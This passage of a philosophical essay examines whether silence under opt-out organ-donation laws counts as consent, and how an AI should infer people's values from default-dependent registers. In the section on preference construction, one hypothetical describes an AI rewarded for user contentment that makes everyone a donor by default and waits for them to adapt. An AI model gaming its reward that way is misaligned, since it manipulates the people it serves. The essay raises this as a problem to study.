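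Den Hartogh and Saunders can avoid part of this problem. Williams and Manson point out that if silence is an act of consent, the person's attitudes have no bearing on whether she has consented. But if silence authorises donation whatever the person thinks, her valid consent is no evidence that she favours it, which makes it harder to learn about attitudes from a register.

Some critics of opt-out would rather require everyone to say whether they want to donate. Symons and Poulden (2022), in *An Ethical Defense of a Mandated Choice Consent Procedure*, argue that opt-out fails to respect autonomy. Saunders (2023), in *Opt‐out, mandated choice and informed consent*, replies that they compare a compulsory question plus public education with an opt-out law alone. A government could write to everyone under either system, and people who must tick something to get a driving licence may tick it as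 thoughtlessly as they accept website cookies. He is right that an explicit yes can be uninformed, but someone who ticked a box at least knew there was a question, which we can't assume about someone who did nothing.

Sabine Dittmar replied in the Bundestag that silence is not a refusal either. That doesn't justify presumed consent, as she conceded, and it doesn't answer Sven Lehmann, who said in the same debate that people should actively say yes to something so sensitive. A surgeon may not operate on a conscious patient merely because the patient hasn't refused. To defend the German bill, Dittmar needs a reason why the absence of a refusal is enough after death.

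### Two ways of getting a dead person's wishes wrong

The philosopher Carl Cohen offered one such reason in *The Case for Presumed Consent to Transplant Human Organs After Death* (1992). He argued that most people would want to donate, so presuming that they do follows more people's wishes than presuming that they don't. Gill (2004), in *Presumed consent, autonomy, and organ donation*, develops the argument by comparing the mistake of taking organs from someone who did not want to donate with the mistake of failing to take them from someone who did. Gill thinks that the first mistake is no worse than the second, so the better policy is the one that leads to fewer mistakes.

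We can state the disagreement with two quantities. Let *q* be the share of silent people who want to donate, and let *k* be how many times worse it is to take organs from someone who didn't want to donate than to leave the organs of someone who did. If the law alone decides, opt-out does less harm when *q* is greater than *k*(1 − *q*), or equivalently when *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, more than half of silent people must want to donate for opt-out to do less harm. If taking organs wrongly is three times as bad, the share must be more than three quarters.

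Veatch's 25% figure therefore doesn't answer Gill by itself. If a quarter of silent people would refuse, opt-out follows the wishes of three people for each one it wrongs. To reject opt-out on this ground, Veatch has to hold that wrongly taking organs is more than three times as bad as wrongly leaving them. He would probably have rejected this kind of calculation, since he ranked duties such as respect for autonomy above producing good results.

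Gill's argument has a different weakness. *q* concerns only silent people, not the whole population, and many willing people have already registered. If 70% of all English adults want to donate, only about 44% of the silent ones do. Opt-out would then get more silent people's wishes wrong than opt-in would, so it does worse even if the two mistakes are equally bad. Cohen's premise can therefore be true of a country's population but false of the people whose consent the country presumes. People with no preference about donation also don't belong on either side of the calculation.

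Pierscionek (2008), in *What is presumed when we presume consent?*, objects that a presumption should be provisional, whereas removing organs can't be undone. But burying the organs of someone who wanted to donate can't be undone either. A better reason to think it worse to take organs from someone who didn't want to donate is that this involves cutting into their body without permission.

Gill accepts that doctors need explicit permission to touch a living, competent person. He argues that this rule can't apply to the brain-dead, because somebody has to do something with the body whether or not the person left instructions. He thinks the best we can do then is to treat the body as the person would have wished.

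MacKay replies that registration policy concerns people who are still alive and can answer. He imagines a surgeon, Dr Herrera, whose patient Kim may need a blood transfusion while she is unconscious. Many people in the area are Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse transfusions, and Herrera doesn't know Kim's religion. Most patients would accept blood, so Herrera would probably be right to guess that Kim would. MacKay thinks Herrera must ask her anyway, because asking takes little effort, the need may well arise and the answer is likely to matter to her. All three reasons also apply to organ donation.

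The example makes a strong case for asking people, but it doesn't settle what to do about those who don't answer. The Dutch government wrote to every adult, and a quarter never replied. MacKay would allow doctors to take organs from someone who never formally consented but had expressed a clear preference for donation. If the person expressed no preference, he doesn't think removal respects their autonomy, though he accepts that other considerations could outweigh this.

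### A duty to say yes

Saunders's 2010 article defends opt-out without any claim about what silent people have done or would want. It uses the political philosopher David Estlund's idea of normative consent. Most of us accept that consent can be void, for instance if it was given under threat. Estlund suggests that a lack of consent can also be void, if it was wrong to withhold it. For example, if your room-mate wrongly refuses ever to let you play your radio, you may sometimes play it anyway.

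According to Saunders, most people have a duty to let others use their organs after death, since this saves lives and burdens the dead very little. He concludes that doctors may treat those who said nothing as if they had consented. He compares this to inheritance, where people may leave their property to whomever they like, but the next of kin inherit if there is no will. People can still opt out of donation, even from mere squeamishness. Saunders thinks those who opt out for that reason act wrongly but have a right to refuse, just as patients may refuse treatment for bad reasons.

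Estlund's own exception is a problem for this argument. He says it may be wrong for someone in a committed relationship always to refuse sex, but that doesn't permit the partner to go ahead. He suggests that many of the refusals that remain binding even when they are wrong concern the body. Saunders admits that he can't say exactly what separates this case from the radio case, and donation seems closer to sex because it too concerns the body. Saunders would respect explicit objections to donation, but a partner's silence doesn't permit sex either, even if the partner ought to agree. He could reply that the dead have less at stake than the living, but then his argument relies on the same contrast between the dead and the living as Gill's does.

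Saunders's argument also depends on people knowing the rule. He says that someone whose religion requires an intact burial has no duty to donate, so doctors can't treat her silence as consent. He assumes that religious groups will hear about the law and that people with such strong beliefs will register an objection. If one of them doesn't, the law will still treat her silence as consent.

The Bundestag reports that in the German debate, Karl-Josef Laumann, the health minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, thought it reasonable to expect people to document their wishes, and entirely acceptable if they did not want to donate. This duty to answer is weaker than a duty to donate, and easier to defend. But a person who neglects it still hasn't answered, so the duty can't make her silence count as consent.

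### Whether nudging people into donation respects them

An opt-out law might satisfy all these conditions and still seem objectionable because it relies on inertia. In *The Ethics of Organ Donor Registration Policies* (2016), MacKay and Robinson argue that taking advantage of people's cognitive biases is disrespectful because it bypasses their ability to reason. They make the same criticism of opt-in, which also has a default. They think requiring people to answer a question about donation may respect autonomy better, though they concede it is coercive.

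Whyte, Selinger and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Nudge, Nudge or Shove, Shove* (2012). They criticised Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging, for recommending a compulsory question about donation without considering how people would interpret it. Whyte and colleagues preferred to make donation the default, teach people how to opt out, let families veto donation, and have trained coordinators talk to relatives.

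Sunstein thinks that MacKay and Robinson have misidentified what bothers people. In *Autonomy by Default*, published by Bioethics Today, he compares donation with voter registration. Oregon and California have begun registering eligible residents automatically unless they opt out. This relies on inertia as much as presumed consent does, but few would call it an insult to anyone's reason. Sunstein thinks the public objects to presumed consent because people believe that no one should lose parts of their body without explicitly agreeing, even at death. This also explains why opt-in seems less troubling, although people are just as likely to stay with its default, since the bodies of those who do nothing are left whole.

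If Sunstein is right, making the opt-out form shorter or the advertisements clearer would not satisfy most opponents. They want the person concerned to say yes, and even an improved opt-out system would infer consent from silence.

### Permission without approval, approval without permission

Even if a silent person has consented in the way den Hartogh describes, her consent doesn't show that she thinks donation is right. She is giving permission only for her own body, and she can withdraw it tomorrow without admitting that she was mistaken. If she judged donation to be right, that judgment would also apply to other people in similar circumstances, and she couldn't drop it without accepting either that it was wrong or that the circumstances had changed.

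People can give permission without having a moral view on donation. Even someone who thinks it is wrong to remove organs from a brain-dead body might not object, because he doesn't expect to die in intensive care.

A person can also approve of donation and still refuse permission. *I am in favour of organ donation*, a survey of British health workers, includes a comment from a long-registered donor who was furious about the English opt-out law and left the register in protest. "It is MY gift to give, not theirs," the respondent wrote. Nothing in the comment suggests that they had come to think donation wrong.

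Normative consent separates permission from approval even further. Saunders argues from his own judgement that people ought to donate, which the silent person doesn't have to share. If his argument succeeds, doctors may act as if she had agreed, but her silence is not evidence that donation is right.

### When keeping the default could be endorsement

Thaler and Sunstein say a nudge should make people's lives go better "as judged by themselves", so that officials don't impose their own preferences. This standard might seem to connect the choices people make by following a default with what they approve of. Beraldo and Karpus (2021), in *Nudging to donate organs*, ask when an opt-out law would meet the standard.

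They identify three requirements. People must have a definite and fairly stable preference for donating. That preference must reflect everything they care about. For example, Alice wants to save lives but also holds a religious belief that counts against donation, so we would have to know how she herself weighs the two. Finally, the preference must have existed before the government introduced the nudge, since otherwise the nudge may have created the approval that is supposed to justify it.

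Whether people meet these requirements depends on why they follow the default. A man who has decided to donate but keeps putting off the form meets all three, and opt-out gives him what he already wants. Someone who has avoided the decision has no definite preference, so he fails the first. Beraldo and Karpus think the standard also fails for people who take the default as advice. A woman who wants whatever the experts recommend gets what she wants under both opt-in and opt-out, so her wishes give no reason to switch.

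The last case is a serious problem for Sunstein's standard. Suppose a country adopts opt-out, and a year later most citizens are content to be donors. It then returns to opt-in, and a year later most are content not to be. Both reforms pass if we judge them by what people think afterwards, but may fail if we judge them by what people thought before. It isn't clear how often people's judgement follows the default in this way. Beraldo and Karpus cite a study of 15 European countries in 2002 that found people more willing to donate where opt-out applied, but a later European survey showed no clear difference. Even the earlier result might only mean that countries where people already favoured donation were more likely to choose opt-out.

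Beraldo and Karpus suggest a looser test for people who have avoided the subject, which is to ask what they would prefer if they could bring themselves to think about it. A squeamish man may care about strangers, have no religious objection and not mind whether his corpse is kept intact. These values suggest that he would choose to donate. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on what we know of his values and not on his silence, because he would have been just as silent if he had dreaded having his organs removed.

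A person can come to endorse a choice that the default first made for her. Suppose an Austrian woman learns that she is a donor because of a legal rule, and that she probably wouldn't be one if she lived in Germany. If she then considers the matter, decides to remain a donor, and can give a reason other than already being one, she endorses her choice in the sense used here. The default's role in making her a donor doesn't discredit that endorsement. People get many of their convictions from their parents, and we don't dismiss the ones that survive scrutiny.

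For silence to count as consent, a person must make a decision as well as know about the default. Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024), in *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, asked 1,518 people in the United Kingdom whether they agreed to being nudged, then made a charitable donation the default for everyone. The default was equally effective for those who had agreed and those who had not. Donating to charity is a much smaller matter than donating organs, but the result shows that people can go along with a default even after declining to be nudged.

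A person might also endorse a choice because she trusts the default as advice. For that trust to be well founded, officials should know something relevant that she doesn't, and they should have chosen the default because of it, so that they would have chosen differently if the facts had been different. A health ministry plausibly meets this condition on how many patients need organs or how reliably doctors establish brain death, but it has no special knowledge of how much she should care about an intact body. Her trust can therefore support a considered preference or permission more easily than a moral verdict, because officials are no better placed than she is to reach that verdict.

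### Whether framing makes moral judgements unreliable

The evidence about defaults so far has mostly concerned choices, but moral judgements can also change with the framing of a question. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme had a certain outcome and the other was a gamble with the same average result. When the description gave the number of people who would be saved, 72% preferred the certain outcome, compared with only 22% when it gave the number who would die.

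Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008) argues from such results that we are not justified in trusting moral intuitions without further reasons to support them. If the wording or order of a question changes the answer but makes no moral difference, at least one of the answers is wrong. A person who has only her immediate reaction can't tell whether the wording produced it.

Joanna Demaree-Cotton replied in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016) that the existence of framing effects is not enough to show that moral intuitions are unreliable, because it also matters how likely the wording is to determine a person's judgement. She re-examined the evidence and concluded that intuitions exposed to framing are much more reliable than they had seemed.

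The larger the framing effect, the fewer people could have given the same answer under both wordings. If 60% of people call an act wrong under one wording and 50% under another, up to 90% might have answered the same way both times. In the disease experiment, at most half could have done so (22% choosing the certain outcome and 28% the gamble under both descriptions). In the donor experiment with the imaginary state, at most 60% could have. But an answer that doesn't change may still be wrong, since a person can hold the same prejudice under every wording. Demaree-Cotton's reply makes framing a weaker reason to distrust moral judgements, but it doesn't give an independent reason to trust them.

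Also, a default probably matters morally, whereas the order of two questions does not. The ratings Davidai and colleagues collected suggest that people see refusing to donate as worse under opt-out than under opt-in. This could be a framing error or a sensible response to a real difference, since actively withdrawing from a common arrangement may express something that failing to volunteer does not. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument applies only if it is a framing error. A person's opinion of the surgery itself is a better test, because the surgery is the same under both rules.

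### Reversing both defaults

Legislators and voters can become attached to a rule simply because they have it. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this. If someone thinks that both increasing and decreasing a quantity would be bad, they should explain why the present level happens to be the best one. If they can't, we have reason to suspect a bias towards the status quo.

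We can rank donation laws by how much permission doctors need. German law now accepts a yes from either the dead person or the next of kin. The opt-out bill would require less, and a rule that accepted only the dead person's own yes would require more. Lehmann opposes the bill because he believes only the person concerned should decide about his or her body. Taken strictly, this also counts against the present law, which lets relatives authorise a donation that the dead person never mentioned. If Lehmann would keep the relatives' role, he needs another reason, perhaps that they know best what the person would have said.

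The test applies to Dittmar as well. If requiring less permission is an improvement because it saves lives, she has to explain why doctors shouldn't ignore objections too. She can answer that doctors can learn what a person wanted from an objection but not from silence. Both politicians can therefore defend the limits they set, and the test gives no reason to think either is merely attached to a familiar rule.

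Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal, which suits the two defaults better. If a computer failure destroyed Germany's records of who had agreed to donate, parliament might adopt opt-out to prevent a fall in transplants. If technicians recovered the records years later and Germans did not want to return to opt-in, that would suggest opt-out was worth having even without the failure. Similarly, if a scandal made Austrians distrust their hospitals, parliament might adopt opt-in to reassure them. If Austrians did not want to return to opt-out once the scandal had passed, that would suggest opt-in was the better rule all along.

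If both countries preferred to stay where they were, the two results would support opposite defaults. People might have good reasons for this preference, because changing the law again would be expensive and could damage trust. Brazil abandoned its opt-out law after people came to believe that it had increased mistrust of the health system. But such reasons favour keeping whichever law a country already has. An Austrian and a German who each defend their national rule this way agree about the drawbacks of reform, but haven't yet said which default is right.

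## Whether an AI should extrapolate from default-dependent consent

Anna lives in Salzburg, Austria, and Jonas lives just across the river in Freilassing, Germany. Neither has ever recorded a decision about organ donation, and both would rather not think about it. If an AI system learning what people value had only the two national registers as evidence on this subject, and it treated donor status as approval, it would conclude that Anna approves of donation and Jonas doesn't. If they swapped homes, it would reverse both conclusions. From the 2003 figures, it would infer almost unanimous approval among Austrians and 12% approval among Germans.

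These conclusions are plainly wrong, but it is harder to say what the AI should conclude instead. Anna and Jonas might share an opinion that is recorded wrongly under one of the two laws, or neither might have an opinion, and the registers are consistent with either.

### What Anna and Jonas would want on reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together, rather than simply act on what they now choose. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his volition, Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would want under those conditions.

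Some people follow a default because of a false belief. For example, someone may stay off the donor register because they wrongly believe that doctors try less hard to save registered donors. If they would sign up on learning the truth, the AI only has to correct that one belief. But many people who stay silent have no false belief to correct, and they may also have no preference for the AI to extrapolate.

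Yudkowsky uses "spread" to describe how unpredictable a person's volition is. Anna's volition has spread if her answer would depend on which leaflet she read first. He uses "muddle" for wishes that contradict each other, such as those of a person who rejects a banana when he has one and complains when he doesn't. Anna's case may be the reverse if she would be equally content to be a donor or not.

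He also denies that a simple majority is enough for the AI to act on. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Agreement counts for more when it is active and people have settled reasons for it. By that standard, the fact that 99.98% of Austrians have not objected would be very weak evidence of a shared wish, because hardly any of them have actively agreed.

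Yudkowsky also wants the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, which is hard to apply to organ donation. Removing an organ seems to count as bringing something about, which would favour opt-in. But Austrian hospitals already work under an opt-out law, and an AI that stopped them would also be intervening. The AI therefore has to decide what counts as leaving things alone, which amounts to choosing a default.

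In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make a more modest proposal, which is to combine people's moral judgements with corrections for ignorance, confusion and bias. Their test case is who should receive a kidney. In Anna's case, ignorance is the easiest of the three to correct, since someone can tell her that Austria has an opt-out law. Bias is harder to correct, because if she keeps the default out of trust in the health ministry, it isn't obvious that she is making a mistake.

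Both proposals start from what individuals want or judge. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that AI developers should not treat preferences as basic. It rejects the view that an AI should maximise the satisfaction of preferences, whether those of one person or the combined preferences of many. Instead, it proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. An AI that assists transplant coordinators could then have a duty to look for recorded wishes and report honestly when it finds none, whatever Anna's preferences are.

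That would spare the AI a lot of guesswork, but people still have to agree on the standards. Sven Lehmann and Sabine Dittmar disagree in the Bundestag about whether doctors may remove organs when someone has said nothing. Asking Germans what they prefer would not settle the dispute if many of them have no preference.

An AI may also be able to influence the preferences it is meant to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, so satisfying the preferences they express is a poor test of whether a system respects them. Suppose an AI designs the donor form and is rewarded when people are content with their status. It could make everyone a donor by default and wait for them to get used to it. Reported satisfaction would then be high even if nobody had ever considered whether to donate.

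### One set of choices, five sets of wishes

To correct for bias, an AI must know which parts of a person's behaviour are bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can't learn this from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. The AI observes only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*), which is what she does in each situation.

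For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can produce that policy whatever the reward function is. So even complete knowledge of what Anna would do doesn't rule out anything she might want.

Suppose the AI knows that Anna would be a donor under opt-out but not under opt-in, because she would not fill in a form under either rule. Each row of the table fully explains this behaviour.

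| What Anna wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To be a donor | She never gets round to filling in forms |
| Not to be a donor | She never gets round to filling in forms |
| Nothing in particular | She keeps whatever status she has |
| Whatever status the law gives her | She always does what she wants |
| The opposite of the status the law gives her | She always does the reverse of what she wants |

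The last row is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI can't rule it out by choosing the simplest explanation, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the planner together. The last three rows are among the simplest explanations, because a program can construct them from Anna's behaviour with very little extra code. A realistic account would be longer, since it would have to specify how much she procrastinates, how squeamish she is and when each matters. Reversing both the wants and the planner gives an explanation of about the same length, so the AI can't use simplicity to work out even whether she wants something or its opposite.

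These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, and support this with informal arguments. One argument is about anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences how much people will pay for something. Besides knowing that anchoring exists, an AI would need to know how strong the effect is for each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The same is true of defaults, whose effects vary widely between studies.

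Asking Anna does not fully solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says, "I keep meaning to object", most of us would believe her, but only by assuming that people usually describe their own wishes sincerely. An AI can't derive that assumption from her behaviour without assuming something else about her. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They think people share many of them, since we often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. So the result means that an AI needs some human judgement about what counts as a mistake before it can choose between the five rows, not that all five are equally believable.

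### Trusting the register, or only the choices that hold

An AI interpreting donor registers could treat each person's status as their verdict on donation, discard choices that change with the default, treat the default as a bias and correct for it, or question people in several ways and keep only the stable answers. Each approach relies on a different normative assumption.

Counting register status has some advantages. The register covers everyone and has legal force, and an AI that relies on it doesn't need its own theory of what people secretly want. Where objecting is easy, silence also suggests that a person has no strong objection. Register status works best for an AI that only has to help a hospital follow the law.

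If an AI treats default consent as evidence of moral views, however, the views it infers will depend on the default parliament sets. It would infer that a Dutch adult who ignored both the old register and the letters of 2020 disapproved of donation before the reform and approved of it afterwards. It would report this moral change in millions of people who had done nothing.

The AI avoids this mistake if it discards choices that flip when the default changes. It keeps only the consistent choosers and doesn't have to guess why everyone else followed the default. Anna and Jonas would both drop out of the data, and the AI would treat their views as unknown. This caution is useful for a system that might otherwise act confidently on a false belief.

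But people who would choose the same under either default may not be typical, as Goldin and Reck's pension study suggested, so the AI might present a committed minority's opinion as Austria's. Discarding choices that change with the default also assumes that they reveal nothing. That could be unfair to someone whose choice changes with the law because she consistently thinks a good citizen should go along with shared arrangements.

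### Correcting for the default

An AI could correct for the default instead of discarding everyone who followed it. This would be better if the AI had a correct model of why each person stayed silent. If Jonas wants to donate but keeps putting off the form, for example, treating his inaction as procrastination gives the right answer. Researchers already build such corrections into programs that infer preferences from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which a program estimates both what a person wants and how short-sighted she is.

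An AI may instead learn a badly wrong model of the default effect. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", language models given one person's answers to over 500 questions and then used to predict that person's answers to new ones. The team, which included Eric Johnson, reused the exact wording of his and Goldstein's donor experiment in one test. They randomly assigned 600 people to opt-in or opt-out and put each person's twin in the same condition.

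Among the people, 61% agreed to be donors under opt-out. About 57% must have agreed under opt-in, since the average was 59% and the two groups should have been of similar size. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Among the twins, the models imitating these people, 88% agreed under opt-out and roughly 54% under opt-in. An effect like the one in the original experiment therefore appeared in the models' answers but not in the people's.

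Peng and colleagues suspect that the donor experiment appears often in the models' training data. In a second test, which asked about green energy and renamed the options, the default had a large effect on the people but no significant effect on the twins, which supports this explanation. The human result in the donor experiment is further reason to doubt the 40-point effect Johnson and Goldstein reported, although these participants had already taken part in many experiments on biases and may have been harder to influence.

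If an AI used the twins to correct the human answers, it could make them much less accurate. Given 61% agreement under opt-out, it would subtract the twins' opt-out effect of about 34 points and infer that only 27% would sign up under opt-in, when the true figure was about 57%. The twins were not much better at predicting individuals. They matched their own person's donation choice 58% of the time, while guessing that everyone would agree to donate would have been right 59% of the time.

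Language models can also follow defaults. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) gave seven models the role of one of four players who could each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool. The researchers pre-filled a number and measured how much this raised the probability that a model would choose it. The probability rose by 53 percentage points on average when the prompt neutrally stated that the model could change the number, by 70 points when it presented the number as the system's suggestion, and by 42 points when it told the model to select whatever number it preferred.

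The averages hide large changes in individual models. When 18 tokens was filled in as the default, Llama 3.3 chose 18 with 99% probability under the neutral wording, but almost never when told to select the number it preferred. In a second game, where players contributed to a common fund, the same permissive wording again had the weakest effect, but two models barely responded to defaults.

Montero-Porras and colleagues measured only a model's first choice and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT models, so other systems may behave differently. They also avoid describing the shifts as changes in the models' preferences. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), which covers older models, likewise found that most took the default far more readily than people did, but Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined it.

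None of these games involved donation, but an AI that has to infer Anna's wishes may also work from a form with a status already filled in. Developers can test whether that status affects the AI's estimate of what she values by giving it the same facts about her with the status box marked "donor", marked "non-donor" and left blank. If the estimate changes even though the AI knows the law assigned the status, the AI has added a default effect of its own.

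### Asking again and keeping what is stable

The most direct remedy is to ask people several times. An AI could ask Anna about donation with opt-in wording, opt-out wording and no default, some weeks apart. It could start with reasons for donating one time and reasons against another time, and ask her to explain each answer. If she kept giving the same answer, for reasons unrelated to her current status, that would be much better evidence of endorsement than a register entry. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) similarly proposes repeated questioning to distinguish deeply held views on who should receive a kidney from passing judgements.

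Answers to moral questions can vary even when no default is involved. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed, for example, in how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and only the order of the patients and their characteristics changed.

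When nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, individuals almost always repeated their own answers. On the four pairs that really divided participants, people went against their usual answer between 10% and 14% of the time. In the larger of the two studies, only 5 of 52 people were consistent on every repeated pair. Haste doesn't seem to explain this, because people took longer to give the answers that differed from their usual ones. They were least consistent when they appeared to give the two patients similar priority.

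Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement came from the modelling itself, since models of an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time. Even so, an AI that learned someone's moral views from one session could have learned noticeably different views from another.

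These participants were few and mostly American, and they had nothing at stake. They were also deciding who should receive a kidney, not whether to give one. A decision about one's own body might be steadier because it matters more, or less steady because it is more unpleasant to think about. Some of the apparent instability may not be a change of mind, since a person who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently on different days.

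The more matching answers an AI requires before it treats a preference as stable, the more people it excludes, including those with fairly steady preferences. Suppose Anna gives her usual answer 85% of the time, and each answer is independent. She has about a 52% chance of giving the same answer four times in a row, so a rule requiring four matching answers would exclude nearly half of the people like her. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would still pass 12.5% of the time. Requiring ten matching answers would exclude almost every coin-tosser, but also about 80% of people as steady as Anna.

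Asking people about their values can also change their answers. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues told participants that an AI had assessed their morality from 14 questions, but the assessments were random. People who read that they would care more about life expectancy then favoured patients with higher life expectancy when allocating kidneys. If an AI told Anna after two sessions that she seemed to value generosity, her third answer might agree with the first two partly because of that remark, and she could pass the stability test with a view that the AI had helped to create.

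A stable answer about what Anna wants for herself is not enough to show her moral verdict. The AI must also ask her whether people ought to donate, or whether an opt-out law is fair. Even a stable answer to those questions could be a prejudice.

There may also be no single answer to find. Suppose one idealised version of Anna spends a year with patients waiting for transplants, and another spends a year with bereaved families. Both learn only true things and think carefully, but the first decides to donate and the second decides not to. The AI could imagine a version of her who does both, but the order might matter, and it would still have to decide how long she spends with each group.

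In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that different ways of idealising a person may give different results, with no further fact to settle which is right. He concludes that people can't forever aim to approximate an ideal version of themselves and must create who they are, often in the present. If he is right, some people who follow a default need to make a decision that no analysis can find in them beforehand.

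This doesn't make every extrapolation arbitrary. Any version of Jonas that knew the facts would drop his false belief about doctors, and many people would probably reach the same answer by every reasonable route. The AI could say with some confidence what those people would approve of. If Anna's two idealised selves disagree, the AI should report the disagreement rather than average it into a mild preference for donation.

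### When the person can no longer answer

Suppose that Jonas is brain-dead in intensive care and his sister has no idea whether he wanted to donate his organs. An AI can't ask him, but she might welcome a prediction. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a similar tool for treatment decisions, the patient preference predictor, in 2014. It would estimate what treatment an incapacitated patient would choose, based on how people of similar age, sex, religion and so on had answered large surveys.

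Some critics felt that this would treat the patient as a member of a group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed a language model trained on the individual's own data, which they called a Personalized Patient Preference Predictor (P4), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Critics have attacked that version too, including in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. The proposers' reply, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, still describes a tool they envision, not one that hospitals can use.

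The choice of training data would be especially important in organ donation. If developers trained a model on Austrian and German registers, the strongest predictor of donor status would be country of residence. The model could predict status very accurately without any information about people's wishes. Rid and Wendler's plan to use surveys avoids this problem, as long as the survey has no default and lets people say they are undecided.

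Even good data would leave some people unpredictable. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life care preferences in unexpected ways. The digital twins had far more information about each person than most hospitals could collect, yet they did no better on donation than guessing yes every time.

Even a correct prediction of Jonas's choice would not be his consent. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports an Italian ethics committee's warning that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as an expressed wish. An old message in which Jonas praised a friend for donating a kidney might help his sister decide, but he didn't write it to authorise anything. The AI should show her the message and say how uncertain its inference is. If it told her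 only that Jonas was "73% likely to consent", she might take the number as his answer.

Yudkowsky would have a young AI stop and call a programmer when people's wishes are too unpredictable to extrapolate. A hospital doesn't have time for that, because Jonas's organs will deteriorate. If the AI can't tell what he wanted, it should say so, and his sister will have to decide under the law of the country where he lived.
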